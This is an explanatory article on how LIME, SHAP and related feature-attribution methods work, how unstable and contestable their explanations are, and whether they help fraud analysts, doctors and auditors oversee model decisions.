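# Do feature attributions help or harm the people who oversee model decisions?

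## What is a feature attribution, and who uses one to oversee a model?

A feature attribution is a score that measures how much one input to a machine-learning model contributed to a particular output. If a model rates a card payment as risky, the attributions divide that rating among the model's inputs, such as the amount, the shipping address and the time since the customer's last purchase. The two best-known methods for computing the scores, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017, when the most accurate models were already too complicated for anyone to read directly. Companies now often show the scores to the people who must accept, correct or audit a model's decisions. Experiments can test whether the scores help these people do their jobs better, but the experiments are hard to follow without knowing how the methods work and what the people reading the scores have to decide.

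Fraud review is a typical case. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the process at one online retailer. A model gives every payment a risk score. Analysts must accept or decline each payment whose score falls in a "review band" near the decision threshold, where the model is least certain. They see the payment's details, its risk score, and the six of the model's 111 features that contributed most to the score. Features that pushed the score up appear in red, and those that pushed it down appear in green.

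*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used a similar screen in an experiment on whether such displays improve decisions. The screen shows the risk score, the percentile (how the score ranks among all cases), and a bar chart of the four largest attributions. The software also generates short "reason codes" from the same numbers, such as "Age value of 70 is high", and shows them beside the chart. The analyst then chooses "risk" or "no risk". If the longest bar is for the billing email, the analyst knows that the email address counted heavily against this customer, but still has to work out whether it should have.

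Attributions are common at least in finance. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, a third of which used AI to detect fraud. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explaining their models and 64% used SHAP. The survey also reports 72% for "feature importance", which is a general ranking of a model's features rather than a set of scores for one output. It didn't measure how many of these scores reach an analyst and how many stay with the developers. A newer edition came out on October 26, 2026, and put overall AI adoption at 86%, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The 2024 figure was 75%.

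### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only to feed inputs to the model and read its outputs. "Local" refers to the neighborhood of one case, where a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still behave fairly simply. LIME takes four steps to find a simple model that imitates the complex one in that neighborhood.

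1. **Perturb the case.** LIME makes many altered copies of the case. If the case is a text, each copy lacks a random selection of the words. If it is a row in a table, such as a payment, the software swaps in other values, and it needs a sample of real data to know which values are plausible. Jesus and colleagues gave it 100,000 transactions from the model's training set for this purpose and had it make 5,000 altered copies.
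2. **Query the model.** The software runs the complex model on every copy and records the output.
3. **Weight the copies by closeness.** A copy that lacks one word is better evidence about the model's behavior near the original than a copy that lacks nearly all of them. Each copy therefore gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighborhood. The weight is 1 for an exact copy and falls towards 0 with distance.
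4. **Fit a linear model.** LIME looks for the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the recorded outputs, counting errors on nearby copies more heavily. To keep the result readable it allows only a fixed number of features, K. It picks them with the lasso, a regression technique that shrinks unimportant coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of the chosen ones by ordinary least squares.

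The coefficients from the last step are the attributions. A positive coefficient for a word means that the word raises the output for inputs similar to this one.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the case. Explaining an image classifier's prediction took about ten minutes. They acknowledged that no linear model will imitate the original model well if the original is highly nonlinear even close to the case. LIME can measure how badly the imitation fits the altered copies, and they suggested showing users that figure. Since the copies are random, a second run on the same case can give somewhat different scores.

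### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953. Shapley's method divides a team's earnings among its members when some members achieve more together than they would separately. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings.

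The method needs to know what the model would output if some of the features were absent. Most models can't run with blanks in the input, so SHAP fills the gaps from background data, a set of reference cases. Take a lender whose model uses only income and debt and gives an applicant a risk score of 30 out of 100. To find the output with income present and debt absent, the software keeps the applicant's own income, borrows the debt of each background case in turn, runs the model each time and averages the results. Write v for the average obtained in this way, and suppose it comes out as follows:

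| Features present | Average output v |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| income | 16 |
| debt | 12 |
| income and debt | 30 |

An applicant the lender knew nothing about would get 10, and this applicant gets 30. The attributions have to account for the difference of 20.

One way to do this is to reveal the features one at a time and see how much each changes the score. If income comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 16, a contribution of 6, and debt then raises it from 16 to 30, a contribution of 14. If debt comes first, it contributes 2 (from 10 to 12) and income contributes 18 (from 12 to 30). There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's rule averages each feature's contribution over both. Income gets (6 + 18) / 2 = 12 and debt gets (14 + 2) / 2 = 8, which add up to the 20-point gap between the two scores.

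Income alone adds 6 points and debt alone adds 2. The remaining 12 points appear only when the model has both facts, perhaps because it treats a large debt on a small income as especially risky. The Shapley value splits that joint effect equally, so income gets 12 points in total and debt gets 8.

For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

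where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount by which the output changes when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features both shares are one half, which gives the plain averages above.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula mainly with a uniqueness theorem. It applies to explanations that consist of a starting value plus one score per feature, and it sets three conditions. The starting value and the scores must add up to the model's actual output ("local accuracy"). A missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score must not fall ("consistency"). Only the Shapley values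 meet all three conditions. But the theorem assumes a given way of filling in absent features, and there are many. The software can draw values at random from real cases, draw them only from cases similar to the one being explained, or use a single reference case (a baseline), such as the average customer. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight such variants. Each yields its own Shapley values, so the choice of background data can change the scores even though the formula stays the same.

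The formula also takes a lot of computation. A model with d features has 2^d subsets of features, because each feature is either present or absent. Two features have four subsets, as in the table, and twenty have about a million. The retailer's fraud model has 111 features and so roughly 2.6 × 10³³ subsets, and the software would have to run the model on a whole set of background cases for each one. In practice, it must sample. One approach puts the features in random orders, reveals them one at a time and averages what each feature added.

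Lundberg and Lee's own version, Kernel SHAP, draws random subsets of features and fits a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. LIME's closeness weights are a sensible guess, while Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression return Shapley values. Those weights are infinite for the empty subset and the full one, so in the income and debt example the linear model must give exactly 10 with no features and exactly 30 with both. Of all the ways to split the 20 points between, 12 for income and 8 for debt leaves the smallest error on the other two rows. With LIME-style weights, say 1 for the full case, ½ for each case with one feature missing and ¼ for the case with none, the best fit gives income 14 and debt 10. These add up to 24 instead of 20, and the fitted model puts the applicant at about 28.7 when the real score is 30. Lundberg and Lee had this kind of mismatch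 in mind when they objected that LIME can violate local accuracy.

TreeSHAP is a variant for models built from decision trees, and it runs faster because it uses the structure of the trees. Jesus and colleagues used it for the retailer's model. It is especially relevant to finance because gradient boosting, which usually combines many small trees, was the most common type of model in the 2024 survey, at 32% of all uses.

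### Heatmaps

A single pixel means little by itself, so for images LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighboring pixels. It treats each patch as a feature and greys out a patch to make it absent. A natural way to display the scores is a heatmap, an overlay that marks the regions that contributed most to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues did something similar for Inception, an image classifier from Google, by showing the patches that supported a given label and greying out the rest of the picture. Other methods, such as DeepLIFT, work backwards through the layers of a neural network and compare each input with a baseline.

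A radiologist who looks at a heatmap over an X-ray is in much the same position as the fraud analyst with the bar chart, except that the heatmap only highlights regions and doesn't name the features in them, as the bar chart does with labels such as "billing email". Some model behavior also can't be explained by highlighting regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the label.

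### Case reviewers and auditors

An overseer is anyone responsible for accepting, correcting, stopping or auditing what a model does. Overseers use attributions to answer different questions. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use.

The fraud analyst and the radiologist are case reviewers. They use a model's advice to decide individual cases, and they need to know whether each output is right. An auditor, who may work inside or outside the company that developed the model, judges the model as a whole and needs to know whether it is sound enough to deploy or keep running.

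A feature attribution can give an auditor enough information to reject a model without giving a case reviewer enough to decide a case. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data can use the ID as a shortcut. It will look accurate in testing, because the test data contain the same correlation, and then fail in a hospital where ID numbers are unrelated to diagnosis. An auditor who finds "patient ID" among the top attributions has good reason to reject the model, however many test cases it got right. A doctor who sees the same attribution for one patient learns that the prediction has no medical basis, but still doesn't know whether the patient is ill.

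Case reviewers and auditors also work under different conditions. A case reviewer has one chart per case and a queue of cases waiting. An auditor can compare many explanations but can't look at all of them, so Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME, a procedure that picks a small set of representative cases with little repetition. Auditors may also lack access to the inside of the model. In the 2024 survey, a third of all AI uses came from outside suppliers, and 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because of this outside supply. LIME and Kernel SHAP work on a supplier's model as long as the auditor can send it inputs.

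### Measuring reliance

Researchers test whether an explanation helps a case reviewer by comparing the model's advice, the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Counting how often people agree with a model is not enough to judge their oversight. Suppose a model classifies 100 payments as fraudulent or legitimate and gets 80 right. One analyst accepts all its recommendations, including the 20 errors, so she also gets 80 right. Her colleague accepts 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. He agrees with the model only 75 times but gets 85 payments right. He shows some underreliance (10 of 80) and some overreliance (5 of 20), but only his oversight improves on the model's accuracy.

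Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance in this spirit. In 20 of them people decided twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice, so that the researchers could see what the advice had changed. When the first decision and the advice disagree, there are four possible outcomes:

| First decision | Model's advice | Final decision | Result |
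|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |

Researchers disagree about how to count cases where the person and the model start with the same wrong answer. An older convention counts these as overreliance if the person keeps that answer. A newer one, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, excludes them because the person might have made the same mistake without advice. It uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the advice when they start out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each convention, so two experiments that both report "overreliance"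 may have counted different things.

These measures suit tests of case reviewers. An auditor accepts or rejects a whole model, so a test of auditors needs a different measure, such as whether they find a fault that the experimenters planted.

Trust and satisfaction with an explanation are attitudes, whereas reliance is a behavior. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, takes this distinction between trust and reliance from earlier work by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Researchers can measure attitudes with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to watch what people do.

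People's trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. Someone may distrust a system but follow it because the job requires it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, found several in which questionnaire answers didn't match behavior, and noted that self-reported trust was still the measure researchers used most. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether people followed the right recommendations. Analysts' liking a bar chart, or feeling more confident with it, is not evidence that they make better decisions.

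### The original hope

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated their hopes for LIME with a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has the flu. LIME lists the symptoms behind the prediction, with sneezing and headache counting for it and the absence of fatigue counting against it. The doctor knows enough about flu to judge these reasons and accept or reject the prediction accordingly. Lundberg and Lee likewise expected that people who could interpret a model's output correctly would trust it appropriately. In fraud detection, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) set out to test the hypothesis that explanations help analysts focus on the relevant data, and Jesus and colleagues conjectured that analysts would perform better with explanations.

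The hope is reasonable, but it requires that the scores correctly describe what the model computed and that the doctor reads them correctly. The doctor must also know something about the case that the model lacked or weighted wrongly, and be willing to act on it. Most importantly, wrong predictions have to come with reasons that look wrong. A doctor can spot a flu prediction that rests on the patient's ID number. But if the model predicts flu from sneezing and a headache that an allergy caused, the prediction is just as wrong and the reasons look sensible.

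Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted explanations because people who don't trust a model won't use it. This second hope can conflict with the first. An explanation that makes people readier to accept advice helps when the advice is right, but an overseer needs to resist that readiness when the advice is wrong.

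## Does the same decision always get the same explanation?

The same decision often gets different explanations. Its scores can change with the software's random sampling, small differences in the input, the attribution method, or the background data. More computation reduces only the variation from random sampling. Two people who choose different methods or background data can both calculate correctly and still report different reasons.

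### Running the software twice

LIME uses randomly altered copies of the case, and Kernel SHAP uses random subsets of features and, in many setups, randomly chosen background cases. A second run therefore gives somewhat different scores. Researchers measure this variation by rerunning the method on the same model and case, changing only the random draws.

In some tests, explanations of the same decision vary very little. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict from 12 census features whether a person earned more than $50,000, and explained 120 of its predictions several times each. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means the features were in the same order. The top three features were typically the same.

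Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times per case on four datasets. They measured how far down the ranking a reader can go before the scores of two features overlap so much that their order means little. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, SHAP's ranking stayed stable at least as far down as LIME's in every case on two datasets, in 96% of cases on a third and in 74% on the fourth.

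Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found much less agreement between runs than Patel did. They ran Kernel SHAP five times on a neural network for tabular data, drawing 100 new background cases for each run, a number that SHAP's own tutorials often use. The leading feature differed in 4.4% of the pairs of runs on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, and in 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 borrowers. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so the software could try every subset of them, and the variation presumably came from which 100 borrowers were drawn as background. Patel's reruns varied the feature subsets, which may be why they agreed more closely.

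The scores moved only a little. But when several features have nearly equal scores, a small change can reorder them, and the order is what a case reviewer sees. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 94%. One run put the loan amount, existing credits and loan duration at the top, while another put savings, checking account and credit history there. This was an extreme case. The typical applicant in the same dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

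Using more samples makes the explanations more consistent. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the set of top three features changed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600. But more samples take more computing time, and even with 100 background cases, explaining 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower.

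Clustering the background data into 100 representative points takes less compute. Repeated runs then agree closely, but they may not match the explanation from the full data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons with clustering, against 6% with random samples. An overseer who checked only whether the explanation was repeatable would have chosen clustering, the less accurate method in this case.

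For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates the scores exactly, so every run gives the same result. Developers can also make LIME or Kernel SHAP repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws. This is useful for record-keeping, but if the fixed seed puts the wrong feature first, every run will repeat the error. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the software several times and reporting the range of each score and how often each feature made the top three.

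### Changing the input slightly

Suppose two customers make almost identical payments and get almost identical risk scores. An analyst would expect their charts to look alike. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested this expectation by searching near each case x for the input x′ with the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where E(x) is the list of attributions for x. A large value means that some tiny change to the input causes a big change in the explanation. They set no general limit for an acceptable value, because that depends on what the explanation is for, and used the measure to compare methods.

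LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a simple linear classifier, but for a small neural network their explanations varied considerably between neighboring inputs. Adding faint noise to images of handwritten digits hardly changed the predicted probability but did change the explanations, LIME's dramatically. Methods that use the model's gradients (how fast the output changes with each input) were generally steadier, though not always. For one photograph of a dog, an invisible change lowered the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different heatmap.

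The noise on the digits was random, but the researchers searched for the altered photograph as a worst case, so it doesn't show how often an analyst would meet such a change. With a random method such as LIME, a search for the largest change can also pick up ordinary variation between runs. Patel controlled for this in 2026 by comparing each change with the change from rerunning the software. Patel replaced people's ages with the midpoint of an age band and left the model unchanged. SHAP's score for age moved by more than it varied between runs under all six ways of drawing the bands, while LIME's did so under only two.

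With the coarsest bands, 94% of people kept the same predicted class, but their SHAP score for age changed by more than it would in 95% of reruns. Their top three features usually stayed the same, so an analyst who checked only those would usually miss the change. It would still matter to a customer disputing how much age counted, because the score for age would be different.

Some of the change in the scores was accurate, because the model received a different age and its output shifted a little for many people. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for a variant of LIME, the ratio above can't exceed the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ sets the width of the neighborhood. The guarantee is therefore weaker for steeper models. If a fraud score jumps once a payment passes $1,000, payments of $995 and $1,005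 may deserve different explanations, and a wide neighborhood would smooth over the jump, which an auditor ought to see. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept such differences when someone is debugging a model and needs to trace every influence on the output, but they want more stability when the aim is to learn about the world that the model describes.

Changing the model can also change the explanation, even when the decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP to compare models of different types that make the same predictions. Their attributions can disagree because the models can use the features differently. Hwang and colleagues retrained models of a single type with new random seeds, and on their two smaller datasets this generally changed the explanations more than new background cases did. If a lender updates its model and the main reason given to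 an applicant changes while the decision doesn't, the new reason may be correct for the new model.

### Choosing another method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a study of what happens when two methods explain the same prediction differently. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions are on different scales. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

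Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top k features of two explanations, counting how many features they share and how many of those have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two compare how the explanations order features the user chooses. If LIME's top three are income, debt and age, and SHAP's are debt, income and rent, two thirds of the features are shared but none has the same rank.

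They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using enough samples that adding more made little difference, so random noise was not the main cause of the disagreements they found. In a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. On a dataset of criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for some defendants. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

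In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendant model and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for their choices were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%), that one chart fitted the participant's intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb to choose, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

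Choosing by intuition is a bad habit for overseers because it leads them to favor the chart on which the model's reasons look sensible and discard the one that might have revealed a problem. At least one participant instead took a chart dominated by age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods calculate different quantities. In the earlier example of a lender that scores applicants on income and debt, LIME-style weights gave 14 and 10 points and SHAP gave 12 and 8, with no arithmetic mistake in either. This accounts for many disagreements, but a method can also estimate its own quantity badly. An overseer with a specific question can still ask which quantity answers it.

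Researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement or make it more useful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it, and lets developers set how much agreement they want. But agreement that developers have trained for is much weaker evidence that the methods have found the model's real reasons. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) instead shows TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME side by side, along with rules extracted from the model, so that a conflict prompts the user to investigate. Three specialists tried the tool and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, although the one with no background in explanation methods had more trouble relating the rules to the scores. Three people are too few to show that the tool improves decisions.

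### Choosing other background data

Even one method with no randomness can give several answers, because every Shapley value compares the case with something. Take a lender that calculates a credit score as

0.1 × income − 2 × late payments

with income in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 40 and 2 late payments scores 4 − 4 = 0. In a formula this simple, with no joint effects, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. If the average income is 50, for example, income contributes 0.1 × (40 − 50) = −1.

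| Comparison (income, late payments) | Score of the comparison | Income | Late payments | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants: 50 and 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Approved applicants: 80 and 0.5 | 7 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| A baseline of zeros: 0 and 0 | 0 | +4 | −4 | 0 |

Compared with all applicants, this person's main problem is late payments, but compared with approved applicants, it is low income. Against a baseline of zeros, which some software uses by default, the same income counts in the applicant's favor. The model, the applicant and the score are identical in every row, and the attributions in each row add up correctly. Each row measures the applicant against a different baseline, and a reader needs to know which one to interpret the row.

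Real background data require another choice. If people with low incomes also tend to miss payments, the software can ignore that connection and combine the applicant's two late payments with anyone's income, or it can use only the incomes of people with similar payment records. Under the second approach, the incomes used are lower on average once the late payments are included, so the late payments get some of the blame that income would otherwise get. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent, which features of real people rarely are.

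Researchers measure the effect by computing the scores under several definitions and comparing the rankings. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this in 2026 and found that their eight variants fell into groups whose members gave similar rankings, and that a baseline of zeros differed from the variants that draw on real cases. They describe fixed baselines as quick to compute but highly sensitive to the developer's choice of reference.

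TreeSHAP and larger samples don't solve this problem, because computation can't determine whom an applicant should be compared with. The best available remedy is to fix the comparison in advance and disclose it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which would tell readers about choices such as the reference cases and the treatment of absent features. Their checklist is for researchers, but a lender could make a similar disclosure in one sentence: "Compared with the average approved applicant, your income lowered your score most." Fixing the comparison also ensures that two applicants with the same record get the same reasons, whichever employee runs the software.

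### Who should compute the explanation?

Disclosure works if the person who picks the settings wants to inform the reader. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between cooperative situations, in which the people who provide and receive an explanation want the same thing, and adversarial ones, in which their interests conflict. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want correct diagnoses. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that an applicant who suspects discrimination may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest.

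Because attributions ordinarily vary, the bank could try several methods and backgrounds and present the most convenient result. An outsider would find this hard to detect, since each result is a genuine output of a recognized method. The model itself may also be designed to mislead. Patel notes that Dylan Slack and colleagues, in work published in 2020, built biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless.

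An explanation from the party under review is therefore that party's own statement about its model, which may well be true but isn't independent evidence. Bordt and colleagues reach this conclusion by legal, philosophical and mathematical argument, and did not measure how often companies choose explanations to suit themselves. The conclusion holds even if companies rarely do this, because an auditor still has to be able to tell the honest cases from the others.

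The same chart can be fine for one purpose and inadequate for another. A retailer's fraud analysts and data scientists both want to stop fraud without turning away good customers, so the analysts have little reason to suspect that someone has manipulated the chart. If the retailer sends the chart to a regulator to show that its model treats customers fairly, the regulator has good reason to want its own chart. A supplier that sells a model to a bank falls somewhere in between, because it wants the model to work but also wants the bank to renew the contract.

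An auditor should therefore choose the method, background data and random draws, and either compute the explanations or have someone with no stake in the result compute them. How much this helps depends on how much access the auditor has.

| What the auditor can get | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The company's explanations only | Read them, with no means of checking |
| The matching inputs and outputs as well | Check that explanations are consistent with the decisions |
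| Permission to send inputs to the model | Run LIME or Kernel SHAP with other settings, or change an input and see what happens to the output |
| The model, its training data and the decision records | Run TreeSHAP on tree models, choose realistic background data, and confirm that this model made the decisions |

Consistency is a weak test, because all three explanations of the credit score above would pass it simply by having scores that add up to the right total. Permission to query the model is much more useful, but Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who has it will usually do better to test the decisions directly than to test the explanations. An auditor who suspects a lender of penalizing older applicants can submit pairs of applications that differ only in age and compare the scores. The result doesn't depend on a background dataset, LIME's random copies, or the attribution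 software. Someone could build a model to look harmless when examined with that software, even if the auditor runs it independently.

Direct tests are also limited, because they cover only the inputs the auditor thinks of changing. Attributions may still be useful for deciding what to try. Where the public won't allow a model's operator any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to prohibit models that nobody can interpret and require ones that are simple enough to inspect or constrained in some other way.

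Query access also doesn't show whether the model the auditor queries is the one used for customers. A company could, by accident or on purpose, provide last year's version. To rule this out, the auditor needs records of real decisions, including the inputs, outputs and model version, and should rerun a random sample of them.

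## What can a reader correctly infer from an attribution?

Two natural readings of an attribution chart can be wrong, even if the scores have no random error and the reader knows which method and background data produced them. A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the feature doesn't matter.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a trial's outcome.

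Take a model with a single feature x and the output

f(x) = x(2 − x)

The output of a one-feature model rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. A lender's model might treat the number of credit accounts this way, if a few accounts show a payment history and many suggest trouble. For a case with x = 1.5 and a baseline of 0, the feature's attribution is the whole difference between the two outputs, 0.75 − 0 = +0.75. But the slope at x = 1.5 is −1, so someone who took the positive score as advice to increase x and moved to x = 1.6 would see the output drop to 0.64.

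Even in the simpler model f(x) = x, a feature can get an attribution of zero although changing it would change the output. Suppose the background data is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and take a case with x = 0. The average output over the background and the output for this case are both 0, so the attribution is 0, but the slope is 1 everywhere. The same happens with the credit score of 0.1 × income − 2 × late payments from the previous section. An applicant with exactly the average income of 50 would get an attribution of zero for income, although every extra thousand would add 0.1 to the score.

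In both examples the arithmetic is right. The attribution compares the case with the background, while the reader wants to know what would happen if the case changed.

### Completeness and linearity

A reader can rely on two mathematical properties of SHAP scores. *Completeness*, which Lundberg and Lee call "local accuracy", means that the scores for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus the model's average output over the background data. *Linearity* means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

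Together they settle what the scores are for any model of this additive kind. If feature j enters only through its own function fⱼ, its attribution is

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − (average of fⱼ over the background)

Because the credit score is additive, a reader can correctly infer that the applicant's two late payments make the score 2 points lower than it would be with the average applicant's one. When features interact, the reader can still trust the total, but how it is divided among the features is partly a convention, like the equal split of the joint effect of income and debt in the earlier example.

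*Integrated gradients*, a method for neural networks, is also complete and linear, under mild conditions on the model. It adds up the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the case. For x(2 − x), this gives +1 on the way up to the peak and −0.25 on the way down to x = 1.5, for a total of +0.75 again. The plain gradient is the slope at the case itself, here −1. It is linear in this sense but not complete, because the slopes at a case don't generally add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. LIME isn't complete either.

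The formula for φⱼ also shows why the two natural readings are wrong. It contains the function's value at the case and its average over the background, but not its slope.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this observation into a general result. They treat the reader as someone running a hypothesis test. The reader wants to know how the output changes when one feature varies within some distance δ of its present value, and has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". One of these is the null hypothesis, and the reader can use any rule to decide from the attributions whether to keep or reject it.

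Two numbers measure how good the rule is. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping "it rises" when the output does rise, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the output falls. Each is computed for the least favorable model, so a rule scores well only if it works for every model the reader might face.

A reader who ignores the chart and always answers "it rises" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A reader who tosses a coin gets one half on each. The two numbers add up to 1 for any such guess, and a rule has to beat that total to be worth using. The theorem is that for every complete and linear attribution method, and every rule for reading its scores,

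specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The first assumption is that the feature can vary around its present value and that the background data include some values outside the neighborhood the reader is asking about. A single training case outside it is enough, and an all-black baseline image normally qualifies. The second assumption is that the possible models include, for each candidate behavior, some that behave that way near the case and are made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

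The proof works by building two models that differ in exactly the respect the reader cares about and still get the same score. Here is such a pair, with the background again spread evenly between −1 and 1, a case at x = 0, and a neighborhood from −0.2 to 0.2:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope up to x = 0.2 | +1 | −1 |
| Slope beyond x = 0.2 | −5.25 | −7.25 |
| Output at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
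| Average output over the background | −1 | −1 |
| Attribution at x = 0 | +1 | +1 |

Near the case, raising x raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B. The reader sees an attribution of +1 for both models, so the reader's rule must reject the claim that the output rises with the same probability h for each. The rule is therefore right about A with probability 1 − h and right about B with probability h, and these probabilities add up to 1.

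Bending the line differently beyond 0.2 changes the average, so model A can have any attribution, not just +1, without any change in its behavior near the case. Because of linearity, the proof can extend this to models with many features by adding up one such function per feature and bending each separately. Any short summary of a complicated model gives some pairs of models the same description. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, whatever a reader asks about the neighborhood, the correct answers for the two models in some of those pairs are opposite.

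### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case. Model B's output drops sharply just outside the neighborhood, and a company may never train a model like it. "Positive means rising" may therefore still hold for most models that people use, but the theorem shows that a reader can't be certain it holds for a particular model without knowing something more about that model.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence about more typical models. They studied the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is 2 or more and a is drawn at random from a bell curve centered on 0. For a case at x = 1 and a background where xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter but fewer than half of the models. An applicant who used the sign of the score to decide which way to change x would do better than chance here, but would still often make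 things worse.

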